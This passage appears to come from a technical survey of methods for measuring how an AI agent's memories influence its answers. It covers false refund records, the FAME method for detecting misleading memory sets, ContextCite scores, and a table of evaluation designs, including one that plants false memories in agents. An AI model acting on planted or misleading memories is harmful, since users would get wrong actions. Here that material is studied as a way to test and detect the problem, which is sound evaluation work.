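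The influence of a false record on these four models' answers went from none to almost complete when only the answer format changed. An engineer who tested the refund line only in a chat window could miss an effect that appears when the assistant fills in a returns form.

The finding that a wrong memory is worse than an empty one doesn't hold for every model. In a test with customer-service tasks, some weaker models took the wrong action even with a blank memory. All the remembered totals were wrong, so the comparison doesn't show whether models would rely more or less on correct ones.

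### Accurate examples that lead to a false belief

A set of memories can mislead a model even if each one is accurate. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false memory" for a belief that a model draws from its memories but that doesn't fit a new situation. In one test, the memory held six film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and every positive review carried the tag "[!]". The model then read a negative review with the same tag. If it called the review positive because of the tag, it had a false memory, even though the labels in its memory were correct.

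Their method, FAME, combines leave-one-out removal with a measurement of the model's internal activity, h. It removes each example i in turn and calculates

shift = average over i of [h(memory without i, new question) − h(memory without i, question from example i)]

The researchers decide beforehand whether the new question should change the model's answer. The negative review should change it, so too small a shift in the right direction is a warning sign. Replacing a positive review with a positive tweet should leave the answer the same, so too large a shift is the warning sign in that case.

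They measured how often each method gave a random case of false memory a higher score than a random sound case. Guessing would score 0.5. The size of the shift alone scored 0.078 on the tagged negative reviews. It usually gave sound cases the higher score, because a large shift there usually meant that the model had adapted correctly. FAME, which also accounts for the expected change, scored 0.922 on the same test and between 0.762 and 0.966 across all four tests of this kind.

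Tran and colleagues also tried ContextCite, the method from the previous section that removes many sentences at random. In six harder tests on mathematics, programming and reasoning, it scored between 0.494 and 0.816, and below 0.6 in four, while FAME scored between 0.716 and 0.861. This is fairly direct evidence that a removal-based influence score can detect misleading memories poorly. FAME does better partly because it includes the researchers' judgement about what the answer should do, which a removal score does not.

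### What each design can establish and what it costs

| Design | Where the facts come from | What it can establish | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating recorded runs (Xu and colleagues) | A judge's reading of other evidence | How often accurate and inaccurate memories appear to help or harm in ordinary work | About five judge calls per delivery assessed; no test of what would have happened without the memory |
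| Crossing two memories (Zhang, Xiang and Chen) | Two histories that the researchers create | Whether a memory steers the choice in the right direction | Requires an exact copy of the present for each memory; covers only constructed cases |
| Planting memories (Chen and colleagues, Srivastava, Kwon) | Tasks with known answers | How much damage a known false memory does | Extra runs for each memory; planted errors may differ from natural ones |
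| Testing for false memory (Tran and colleagues) | The researchers' view of whether the answer should change | Whether a set of memories leads the model to a belief that doesn't fit | Access to the model's internal activity; specially written questions |

To check one refund line, the engineer only needs to run a removal test and read the policy page. The crossed design is more useful before the assistant goes live, because it shows whether the assistant will follow corrections.

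An agent with thousands of notes is harder to check. Xu and colleagues' judge took 77,329 model calls and 31.5 hours to narrow 172,194 entries down to the 714 that the agent had acted on. An engineer could then measure the influence of each of those entries by rerunning the case without it, and could check the entry against its source. This method would miss any entry whose influence left no trace in the recording.
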